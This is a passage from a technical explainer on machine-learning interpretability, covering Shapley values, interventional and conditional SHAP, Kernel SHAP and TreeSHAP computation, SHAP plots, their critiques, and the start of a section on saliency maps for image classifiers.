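The two shares sum to 0.8, the change from 0.1 to 0.9. LIME with a very wide kernel gives coefficients equal to these shares, but its surrogate returns 0.925 for this case instead of 0.9. With three or more features, the coefficients usually differ from the SHAP shares as well.

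For n features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of features that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the group.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions:

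- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole change in value.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every group receive equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- **Additivity:** if the value is the sum of two other values, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those two. For a model that adds up the outputs of many trees, we can therefore calculate the shares tree by tree.

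Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three conditions, because its version of efficiency already covers players who add nothing.

### From games to classifiers

Statisticians first used the Shapley value to divide a linear regression's overall accuracy among its features (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) with applying it to single predictions.

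Štrumbelj and Kononenko begin with the naive Bayes model of survival on the Titanic. For a woman in third class, their version gives a 67% chance of survival, close to the 65% from the raw counts, and her sex is the only feature that raises her chance. They wanted to explain every classifier this way, including those that don't add up evidence from each feature.

Earlier general methods masked one feature at a time, which fails when either of two features is enough to determine the result. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1, and it stays 1 if we hide either value, so both values seem irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead consider every group of features. If both values are unknown, the expected result is 0.75, because three of the four combinations give 1. Learning either value raises it to 1. Whichever value we learn first adds 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.125 when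 we average over both orders.

They also showed that the Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved. In the spam filter, the joint effect of "free" and "winner" is 0.3, so in a message with both words, "free" receives 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 and "winner" receives 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45.

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended Štrumbelj's approach to cover other explanation methods. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods give explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature present. The six methods were LIME, three that already used Shapley values, and two for neural networks (DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation).

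Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only numbers of this form that satisfy three conditions. "Local accuracy" requires the numbers to sum to the prediction, and "missingness" gives zero to any feature absent from the case. "Consistency" requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every group as before, the feature's number must not fall. LIME's usual kernel breaks at least one of these conditions, as the surrogate's inexact output in the two-feature example showed.

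However, the proof assumes a definition of the model's output when only some features are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the unification does not specify which definition to use.

### SHAP values for the Titanic model

SHAP commonly replaces absent features with values from background data and averages the outputs. Here the background is all 2,201 people aboard, and the output is the log-odds of survival from the naive Bayes model.

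With no features known, the average log-odds are −0.87. To add "first class" for the adult woman in first class, we give everyone aboard that status. Each person's status term becomes 1.25, up from an average of −0.04, so the average log-odds rise by 1.29. Because the model adds its terms, the rise is the same whatever else is known. The order in which features are added therefore makes no difference, and each SHAP value is the nomogram's term minus the average of that term over everyone aboard. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models likewise subtracts each feature's average effect.

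The last column of the table uses the background that Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose, in which all combinations of feature values are equally common.

| | Nomogram | SHAP, everyone aboard | SHAP, all 16 combinations equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −0.74 | −0.87 | 0.46 |
| First class | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.03 |
| Adult | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.44 |
| Female | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| Total (from unrounded terms) | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.21 |

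All three columns explain the same prediction by the same model. Being an adult counts ten times as heavily against her in the last column as in the middle one, because children make up half of the 16 combinations but only 5% of the people aboard. A SHAP value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the background.

The division is less simple for probabilities because a feature's contribution depends on the order in which features are included. The model's average probability for everyone aboard is 32.3%. "First class" adds 24.8 percentage points if it is included first but 20.3 if it is included last, because the same step in log-odds changes the probability less as the probability approaches 100%. Averaged over the six possible orders, "first class" adds 22.5 points, "female" adds 35.9 and "adult" subtracts 0.6. Adding these contributions to the 32.3% average gives 90.1%.

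SHAP can also give the same value different credit for different people. "Female" adds 1.82 in log-odds for every woman aboard, but in probability it adds 35.9 points for this woman and 38.6 points for an adult woman in third class. One set of nomogram rulers could not show the probability credits, because each mark would have to move from person to person.

### What "absent" means

The calculation above is the interventional version of SHAP, which keeps the known values and draws the others from everyone aboard. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values. For example, if the only known value is that a person belonged to the crew, the conditional version averages over the crew, who were nearly all men. The two versions agree when features are independent.

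When features are correlated, the interventional version can create impossible cases, as LIME does. To leave out a child's status, it substitutes the status of a random person aboard, which makes the child a crew member 40% of the time. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the other two, so changing that feature alone breaks the relation. They also cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so the explanations look fair.

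The conditional version has the opposite problem. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) demonstrates it with a model that uses only one of two identical features. Suppose the header words "Posting" and "Host" always appear together, in half of all posts. The table shows how SHAP divides the output of three classifiers, each of which outputs 1 for a post with both words and 0.5 on average.

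| The classifier returns 1 if the post contains | Interventional: "Posting" | Interventional: "Host" | Conditional: "Posting" | Conditional: "Host" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Posting" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| both words | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Host" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the top row, the conditional version gives half the credit to "Host", a word the classifier ignores, because anyone who knows that "Host" is present also knows that "Posting" is. The interventional version finds the word each classifier uses, but only by testing posts that contain only one of the two words, and no such posts exist. All three classifiers return the same answer for every real post.

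### The causal argument and its opponents

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because this is hard to compute, they estimated it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional version, and they object to later methods that try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately.

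Their argument separates a person's real characteristics from the entries in the program. A passenger's wealth may have determined both her class and her fare, but the program's output depends only on what someone enters. To find the effect of the entry "first class", we should set it and leave the other entries distributed as before. Observing that a passenger travelled first class is different, because it also changes what we expect her fare to be. In Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference,

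E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here Y is the output, "do" means setting the inputs in S to chosen values, and X_rest is the other inputs, drawn from the data without regard to x_S. The right-hand side is the average that the interventional version uses. Computing it doesn't require knowing which of the real characteristics cause which others.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They took the correct answer to be each coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, and the interventional values came much closer to it. But the interventional version produces this same formula for a linear model, so the experiment adds little to the argument.

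Others see an advantage in giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. A lender's model might ignore ethnicity but use postcode as a substitute for it, and conditional values can reveal this if ethnicity is among the features being scored. Kumar and colleagues attribute this view to Adler and others, who measure a feature's indirect influence on a model.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls the interventional version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data", and argues that neither is right in general. In one example, a model predicts loan defaults, and the paper tests how much applicants could change their predicted risk by setting a feature to its average. It favours the interventional version for most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that the interventional version separates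 the model from the setting where people use it, which is unhelpful for judging the model's effects on real populations.

Conditional values are also difficult to estimate. With d features, an exact calculation needs a separate distribution for each of the 2^d groups of features. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, if only one passenger in the data paid a particular fare, averaging over everyone with that fare returns her prediction. If the fare is the first feature added, it then appears to explain her whole prediction, even if the model ignores it. They also analyse an alternative, Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent features from a single chosen case.

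They also object that, when a model simply adds two features, both versions can give the features different credit even if their values are the same. This happens when the features have different averages. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is reasonable, because the value farther from its average explains more of the difference between the prediction and the average output.

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about which version to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial. The causal argument is convincing for someone who wants to know which inputs a program uses. The conditional version is better suited to finding out what can be inferred about the output from a feature, whether or not the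 program uses that feature.

Neither version shows which features matter outside the model. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of classifier to identify people who had suffered a heart attack, using ten features of 1,500 people from the UK Biobank. The classifiers were about equally accurate, and SHAP ranked the same three features highest overall. But body mass index came third for one model, seventh for another and last for the other two. Models can reach similar accuracy by relying on different correlated features, so this disagreement is not necessarily an error, but a doctor who took one model's ranking as a list of the main risk factors would be misled.

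### Duplicated features, products and advice

Kumar and colleagues also question whether the Shapley value is a suitable rule in the first place. One of their objections concerns duplicated features. Suppose "prize" appears in exactly the same messages as "winner", and the conditional version therefore treats knowing either word as knowing both. The spam filter's output is the same as before, but its explanation changes:

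| Words being scored | "free" | "winner" | "prize" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "free" and "winner" | 0.35 | 0.45 | – |
| "free", "winner" and "prize" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Winner" was the most important word and now has half the score of "free". In the same way, including a harmless feature that always accompanies a sensitive one could make the sensitive feature look less important in a bias check. The interventional version avoids this problem if the model doesn't use the duplicate.

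In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019) instead propose dropping the symmetry condition and averaging only over orders that fit what is known about causes, such as those in which a cause joins before its effects. If "winner" causes "prize", the duplicate then receives nothing and the other scores return to their earlier values. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the scores depend so much on what the user already knows.

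They also criticise the additivity condition, without which the Shapley value would not be the only solution. The condition suits models that add up their features but can give uninformative results for others. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero. If their values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1, and each feature receives 0.5. Adding 1 to the smaller value raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by only 0.1. The equal split is defensible as a division of credit, since neither value alone changes the expected output, but it does not show how the output responds to changes in each feature.

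For the same reason, SHAP values can mislead people about how to improve their scores. Kumar and colleagues use the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 scores 2, while the average score is 0, so x receives a value of +2. The person's score is already the maximum, but they might conclude from the positive value that a higher x would raise it further.

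Another objection comes from research on how people explain events. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature because it is necessary, whereas neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues argue that this conflicts with dividing credit among all three causes. The conflict is only partial, because the temperature still gets the most credit. If long wings count as 1 and normal wings as 0, a beetle with both mutations at the right temperature has a Shapley value of 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation.

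### Irrelevant features with high scores

Since 2023, Huang, Marques-Silva and co-workers have argued that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one of the minimal sufficient reasons introduced for k-NN, whose values guarantee the output. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give a small example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*:

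| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The case to explain is the top row. Its first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, so that feature is relevant and the second is irrelevant. If the four rows are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Learning only the first feature changes the average to 1, and learning only the second changes it to 1.25. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

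*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Létoffé and colleagues describe models with continuous outputs that have the same problem. But the effect varies between data sets. In one examined in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

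These results rely on a strict definition of "irrelevant". In the table, the second feature changes the output by 2 whenever the first is 0, so the model uses it. Shapley values explain why the output is 1 rather than the average of 0.75, and that average includes rows where the second feature matters. The calculation therefore correctly explains that difference, but a user who reads a score of zero as "no effect" would dismiss the one feature that settles the prediction.

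Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function, so that a group of features has a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the first feature then gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. In general, a feature gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

The corrected scores lose other information, such as the fact that "winner" raises the probability of spam more than "free" does. The filter predicts "spam" only if both words are present, so each word would receive 0.5. For complex models, checking a guarantee over all possible inputs takes too long, so the researchers' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. The guarantee may not hold for inputs outside that sample.

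Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features chosen by SHAP and nuSHAP for five kinds of classifier on 11 data sets. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for irises. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two methods, which is too strong given the results for irises. Low overlap also doesn't show which ranking is better, because the two methods calculate different quantities.

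Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP based on its practical success, including discoveries published in leading journals and over 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Other researchers suggest that subject experts should check the results, but Létoffé and colleagues consider such checks error-prone for complex models. Neither defence addresses the counterexamples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists among the limitations of Shapley values that they can assign misleading importance "under certain model structures".

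Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. This is reasonable where researchers took a low score as proof that a feature played no part in a prediction. It is less urgent where they used SHAP to suggest features to examine and then tested those features another way.

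## How SHAP values are computed and plotted

A SHAP value is a weighted average of the effects of adding one feature to every possible group of the others, so an exact calculation needs the classifier's output for every group. Each feature is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ groups for n features. The two-feature example has four groups. With 15 features there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768, and each SHAP value averages 16,384 differences in output, one for each group of the other 14 features. If 100 background cases supply the values of absent features, explaining one prediction takes about 3.3 million runs of the classifier.

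Every extra feature doubles the number of feature groups to test. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, exact values are generally infeasible above 20 features, which already form over a million groups. Programs therefore either test a sample of the groups or use a shortcut that works for one kind of model.

### Kernel SHAP

The simplest estimate adds the features in a few hundred random orders and averages what each one contributes. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, estimates all the values at once with a weighted linear regression. Like LIME, it makes copies of the case with some features absent and fits one coefficient per feature. With M features, a copy that keeps k of them has the weight

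π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of groups of size k. If k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The regression must then match the classifier exactly when every feature is present and when none is.

In the two-feature example, a copy with one feature has a weight of 1 / (2 × 1 × 1) = 1/2.

| First feature | Second feature | Classifier's output | Weight | Regression's output |
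|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 | infinite | 0.90 |
| present | absent | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| absent | present | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| absent | absent | 0.1 | infinite | 0.10 |

The exact fits set the constant to 0.1 and make the two coefficients sum to 0.8. If the first coefficient is φ₁, the second is 0.8 − φ₁, and the regression minimises

½ (0.5 − φ₁)² + ½ (φ₁ − 0.4)²

The minimum lies halfway between 0.4 and 0.5. The coefficients are therefore 0.45 and 0.35, the same as the Shapley values.

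LIME's regression gave 0.43 and 0.33 for this case because it uses a different kernel and doesn't force exact fits. LIME gives a copy less weight as more features are removed. Kernel SHAP's weights are symmetric, so with 15 features, a copy that keeps only one feature counts as much as a copy that lacks only one. Either counts 1,716 times as much as a copy with seven or eight features. Basic Kernel SHAP also doesn't limit the number of features in the explanation, and it can average over background data where LIME substitutes a fixed value.

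When there are many features, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of the feature groups. Lundberg and Lee tested this on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of its 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times to see how much it varied. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling random feature orders to reach the same accuracy, particularly when they added a Lasso penalty to the regression. LIME's values could differ considerably from the SHAP values.

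### Sampling error and background data

In the two-feature example, a single random order gives the first feature a value of either 0.5 or 0.4. An average over 100 orders has a standard error of 0.005. The error grows when a feature's effect depends more strongly on the others. Reducing it requires sampling more orders, and a user who explains thousands of cases has to do this for each one.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated the processor time that sampling methods would need for a model of kidney disease with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. The SHAP values would take almost two days, and interaction values, which score pairs of features, would take over three years.

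A better choice of samples reduces the error. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's output for each group of features and its output for the group's complement, i.e. all the features outside it. In the two-feature example these differences are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the first feature's value is half their sum, 0.45. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) therefore fits only the "odd" part of the output, which changes sign when a group is swapped for its complement.

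SHAP values also vary with the background data. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the SHAP software package limits the background to 100 cases when it explains trees. In the naive Bayes model of the Titanic, the SHAP value of "adult" is −0.88 log-odds units times the share of children in the background, or −0.04 when the background is everyone aboard. But a random sample of 100 people would usually contain between one and nine children, so the value would usually range from −0.01 to −0.08. The value of "female", which is 1.82 for the full background, would usually lie between 1.6 and 2.0. The relative error is much larger for age because few children were aboard.

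Some users choose a background of one case. For a k-NN model, SHAP's *Census income classification with scikit-learn* uses an invented person with the median value of every feature. If a real person matches the median on a feature, that feature gets a value of zero. If the only background case were an adult man in the Titanic's crew, the adult woman in first class would get 1.66 for her class, 2.32 for her sex and exactly zero for her age.

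A larger sample makes the values more stable, but the user still has to choose which population to sample from. That choice should depend on the comparison they want to make, for example with everyone aboard or only with other women.

### TreeSHAP

A decision tree tests one feature at each split and returns the number at the leaf where the case ends up. Programs such as XGBoost build models that add up the outputs of hundreds or thousands of trees. TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for these models without sampling groups of features.

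*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the calculation with small trees that score a patient's risk from two symptoms. One tree tests for a cough, then for fever. It returns 90 for both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise, and a quarter of the patients reach each leaf. If a feature is unknown, the program follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. The table shows these weights for a patient with both symptoms.

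| Known features | Neither symptom (0) | Fever only (0) | Cough only (10) | Both (90) | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 25 |
| cough | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 |
| fever | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 45 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90 |

The cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes last, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. Fever adds 20 or 40, which gives 30. An older method by Saabas uses only the order of the tree's splits. It gives the cough 25 and fever 40, ranking fever higher even though the cough raises the score more.

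Repeating this for every group would again take 2ᴹ passes. TreeSHAP instead descends the tree once, following all the groups together. At each branch, it records the proportion of groups of each size that would reach that point, because the Shapley formula weights each size differently. If a feature appears again on the same path, TreeSHAP removes the earlier entry before adding the new one. At each leaf, it calculates how much more weight the leaf receives when a feature is known than when it is unknown, and multiplies the difference by the leaf's number. The sum over all leaves is that feature's SHAP value.

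For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to TLD², compared with TL2ᴹ for the direct calculation, where M is the number of features. In 2018, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features.

The version above is the path-dependent mode, which needs no background data because the trees store how many training cases took each branch. The interventional mode compares the case with one background case at a time. Where the two cases would take different branches, the program follows both and records which features came from which case. It then averages the results over all the background cases, so the amount of computation also grows with their number. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 background cases in their 2019 experiments.

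*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent mode as the most widely used because it is fast, but warns that it can explain equivalent trees differently. Suppose that out of 100 patients, 40 have a cough and fever, 10 have only a cough, 10 have only fever and 40 have neither. A tree returns 1 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for all others. It could test for either symptom first without changing any output, but the explanation for a patient with both symptoms would change:

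| Mode and order of splits | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, cough first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either order | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If only the cough is known, the tree that tests for fever first gives its fever branch a weight of 50%, the share of all patients with fever. Conditional SHAP would use 80%, the share among patients with a cough, so the path-dependent mode doesn't compute conditional SHAP exactly either. Rearranging the splits doesn't change the interventional values, because they depend only on the model's outputs, which stay the same.

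The interventional approach can also explain a model's errors. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict how long hospital procedures take, then swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through later data. The model's overall error did not visibly change, but the SHAP values of the error for one of the rooms changed clearly when the swap began.

Newer algorithms make large background sets practical. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* gives a method whose computation for m background cases and n explained cases grows with m + n rather than m × n. Part of that computation more than triples with each extra level of tree depth, and *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts the method to deep trees.

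### Which models allow exact values

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows when an exact calculation is possible in a reasonable time. The table summarises the results, using "efficient" and "hard" in the same sense as for k-NN. Baseline SHAP uses a single background case.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
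| Linear regression, one decision tree or a sum of trees | efficient | efficient | efficient for independent features, otherwise generally hard |
| Trees that vote for a class | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks | hard | hard | hard |

Conditional SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a single tree, for example when a naive Bayes model describes the dependence between features. Interventional SHAP values can still be computed efficiently for sums of trees, under a much wider range of data distributions than TreeSHAP handles.

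Voting makes exact SHAP values hard to compute because the final class is no longer a sum over trees. For XGBoost classifiers, the SHAP package instead explains the log-odds, which are a sum of the trees' outputs. This doesn't give exact SHAP values for the predicted class.

Exact SHAP values can be computed efficiently for some neural networks. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows this for binarised networks, whose internal values are limited to two options, if the width of the layers and the number of connections stay fixed. Limiting only the number of layers does not help. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes provable bounds on a network's exact SHAP values. If the bounds for two features don't overlap, a user knows which value is larger without knowing either one exactly.

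### Large neural networks and language models

Deep SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also proposed in 2017, calculates SHAP values for a network's simple parts and combines them backwards through the layers. For example, if a part returns the largest of its inputs, then inputs of 5, 4 and 0 with a baseline of zeros give an output of 5, and the exact shares are 3, 2 and 0. The largest input's share is 3 because it raises the output by 5 if it is added before the 4 and by 1 if it is added after, and the two orders are averaged. Deep SHAP multiplies the shares of successive parts as if each part were linear, so the result for the whole network is an approximation.

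Kernel SHAP treats the network as a black box and has to run it many times. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain the classification of one handwritten digit. Another option is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and apply TreeSHAP to the ensemble, a use that *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* mentions as common. The SHAP values are then exact for the trees but describe the network only as well as the trees imitate it.

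SHAP's *Front page example (XGBoost)* notes that the same commands also work for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The features are then usually pieces of the text. A prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰ groups of words, so a program can test only a tiny fraction of them. For each group it tests, it also has to delete or replace the words outside the group. If it deletes them or inserts a fixed filler, it computes a form of baseline SHAP, and the values depend on how the model handles damaged text.

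Larger units, such as sentences, reduce the sampling problem. A prompt of ten sentences has only 1,024 groups, few enough to test them all. The sentences' SHAP values would then be exact for the chosen filler and measure of the model's output, but they wouldn't show which words in a sentence mattered.

### How to read the plots

The SHAP package's documentation demonstrates its plots on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records for 32,561 people. An XGBoost model predicts whether each person earned over $50,000 a year in the 1990s, using features such as age, education and capital gain (profit from selling assets).

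A **waterfall plot** shows one prediction (SHAP, *waterfall plot*). It starts at the bottom with the average output over the background data. Each row then moves the total right (red) or left (blue) by one feature's SHAP value, until the top row reaches the model's output. By default, the plot has ten rows, one of which combines the least influential features.

The running totals between the rows of a waterfall plot are generally not outputs the model would give, although the rows look like steps in a calculation. In the two-feature example, a waterfall could rise from 0.1 to 0.45 for the second feature and then to 0.9 for the first, but the classifier returns 0.5 when only the second feature is present.

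The first person in the Adult data had a capital gain of $2,174, which sharply lowered the predicted probability of a high income. The waterfall plot alone doesn't show how a different gain would have changed the prediction. A plot of the whole data set shows that small gains lower that probability more than no gain does. The documentation doesn't explain why, and recommends retraining the model on resampled data to see how certain such patterns are.

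A **force plot** puts the same numbers on a single line. According to RDocumentation, red segments show what raises the output from the base value, and blue segments show what lowers it. The base value is the average prediction, so it doesn't mark the border between the two classes.

People often mistake SHAP's numbers for probabilities. In *Output value in binary classification task*, asstergi (2018) asked SHAP's developers why the base value and the output for a person in the Adult data both lay outside 0 to 1. The reply was that both were log-odds. Equal steps in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, as on a nomogram.

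SHAP's *beeswarm plot* summarises many predictions. Each feature has a row, and each person has a dot in every row, placed at their SHAP value for that feature. The dot's colour shows whether the person's value for the feature is high or low, and dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. Age is at the top because it has the largest average effect, ignoring sign, and the blue dots for young people lie mostly on the negative side.

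A feature low in the plot can still be important for some people. Capital gain affects the predictions for few people, but for some of them it has a larger effect than any other feature. Sorting features by their largest single effect instead of their average effect moves capital gain to the top.

The ranking is also specific to one model and one background. In the k-NN example on the same data, marital status ranks first. That example uses a different model and a different background, so it doesn't show which caused the difference.

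A **dependence plot** shows one feature, with a dot for each person. The horizontal axis gives the feature's value and the vertical axis gives its SHAP value. For age, the dots rise steeply between 20 and 40. Dots at the same age lie at different heights because the effect of age depends on other features. If every tree in the model has only one split, features can't interact and this vertical spread disappears, as SHAP's *Census income classification with XGBoost* shows.

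The SHAP documentation page *scatter plot* colours the dots for age by education and concludes that highly educated 20-year-olds are less likely to earn over $50,000 than less educated ones. This doesn't follow, because the plot shows only that age counts more heavily against the educated 20-year-olds. Education has its own SHAP value, which could outweigh that difference.

Interaction values can separate a feature's own effect from its joint effect with another feature. In the two-feature example, the first feature adds 0.5 by itself and the second adds 0.4, but together they add 0.8 instead of 0.9. The joint effect is therefore −0.1, and each feature's SHAP value includes half of it (−0.05). A dependence plot can show the first feature's own effect (0.5) and its share of the interaction (−0.05) in different panels.

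The most consequential mistake, which can be made with any of the four plots, is using SHAP to decide what to change to get a different outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. The k-NN example describes its dependence plot as showing how years of education increase the chance of a high income, but the plot shows only how the model's output varies with the education entry. People who stayed in education longer may also have had richer parents or other advantages that the census did not record, and the model's output can rise with education partly because of those advantages. Another year of study could therefore raise someone's income by much less than the plot suggests.

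## How saliency maps are computed for image classifiers

A classifier's saliency map shows which pixels or regions of an image influence its output. The term "saliency map" has an older meaning in research on human vision, a map that predicts where people look first. Researchers check those predictions against recordings of eye movements. The two kinds of map can differ completely for the same image, since a classifier may rely on details that people ignore.

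SHAP can also score pixels, but it usually has to run the network many times. Most saliency methods are much faster because they use derivatives, which a program can compute for every pixel at once.

### The layers of a convolutional network

Researchers developed most of these methods for convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network, which takes a 224 × 224 pixel colour image. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces negative numbers with zero, which is written ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Pooling shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood.

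After five convolutional layers, the network has 256 feature maps, each with only 6 × 6 positions. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer below, turn these maps into a score for each class. Finally, softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

Backpropagation starts from one class score and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the image. This gives the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel.

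### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues to a convolutional network with 1,000 classes. Their method takes an image I₀ and a class c, and treats the network as linear near that image:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S_c is the class score before softmax, and w is its gradient at I₀. The score suits this purpose better than the probability, which can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. A colour pixel has three entries in w, for red, green and blue. The map keeps the largest and ignores its sign:

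M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

A pixel with entries of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a value of 0.7. The score is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels that are bright on the map, but the map doesn't show whether making them lighter or darker would raise the score.

The maps look like scattered dots, denser around the object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 competition, although their network had been trained only with image labels. A map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, so they extended the bright area to neighbouring pixels of similar colour and drew a box around the result. Their error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose training was not limited to image labels. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but this doesn't show that every bright dot matters to the network.

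### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across an image and ran the classifier at each position. The importance of position p is the drop in the probability of the class:

M(p) = f(x) − f(x with the square at p)

In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face with a square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the network predicted "tennis ball" if a ball in the picture was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore not enough to show what determines its output.

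Occlusion measures the effect of a large, visible change to the image, while a gradient describes the effect of a tiny one. Occlusion is also slower, since moving a 32 × 32 pixel square across a 224 × 224 image in steps of eight pixels takes 625 runs of the classifier. The size of the square limits the detail in the map, and choosing its colour means choosing a baseline. Like other methods that mask one thing at a time, occlusion may show little change if an image contains two dogs and either is enough for the prediction.

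### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats a ReLU. In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive when the network made its prediction. The deconvolutional network, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, instead lets the signal through if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), lets the signal through only if both are positive.

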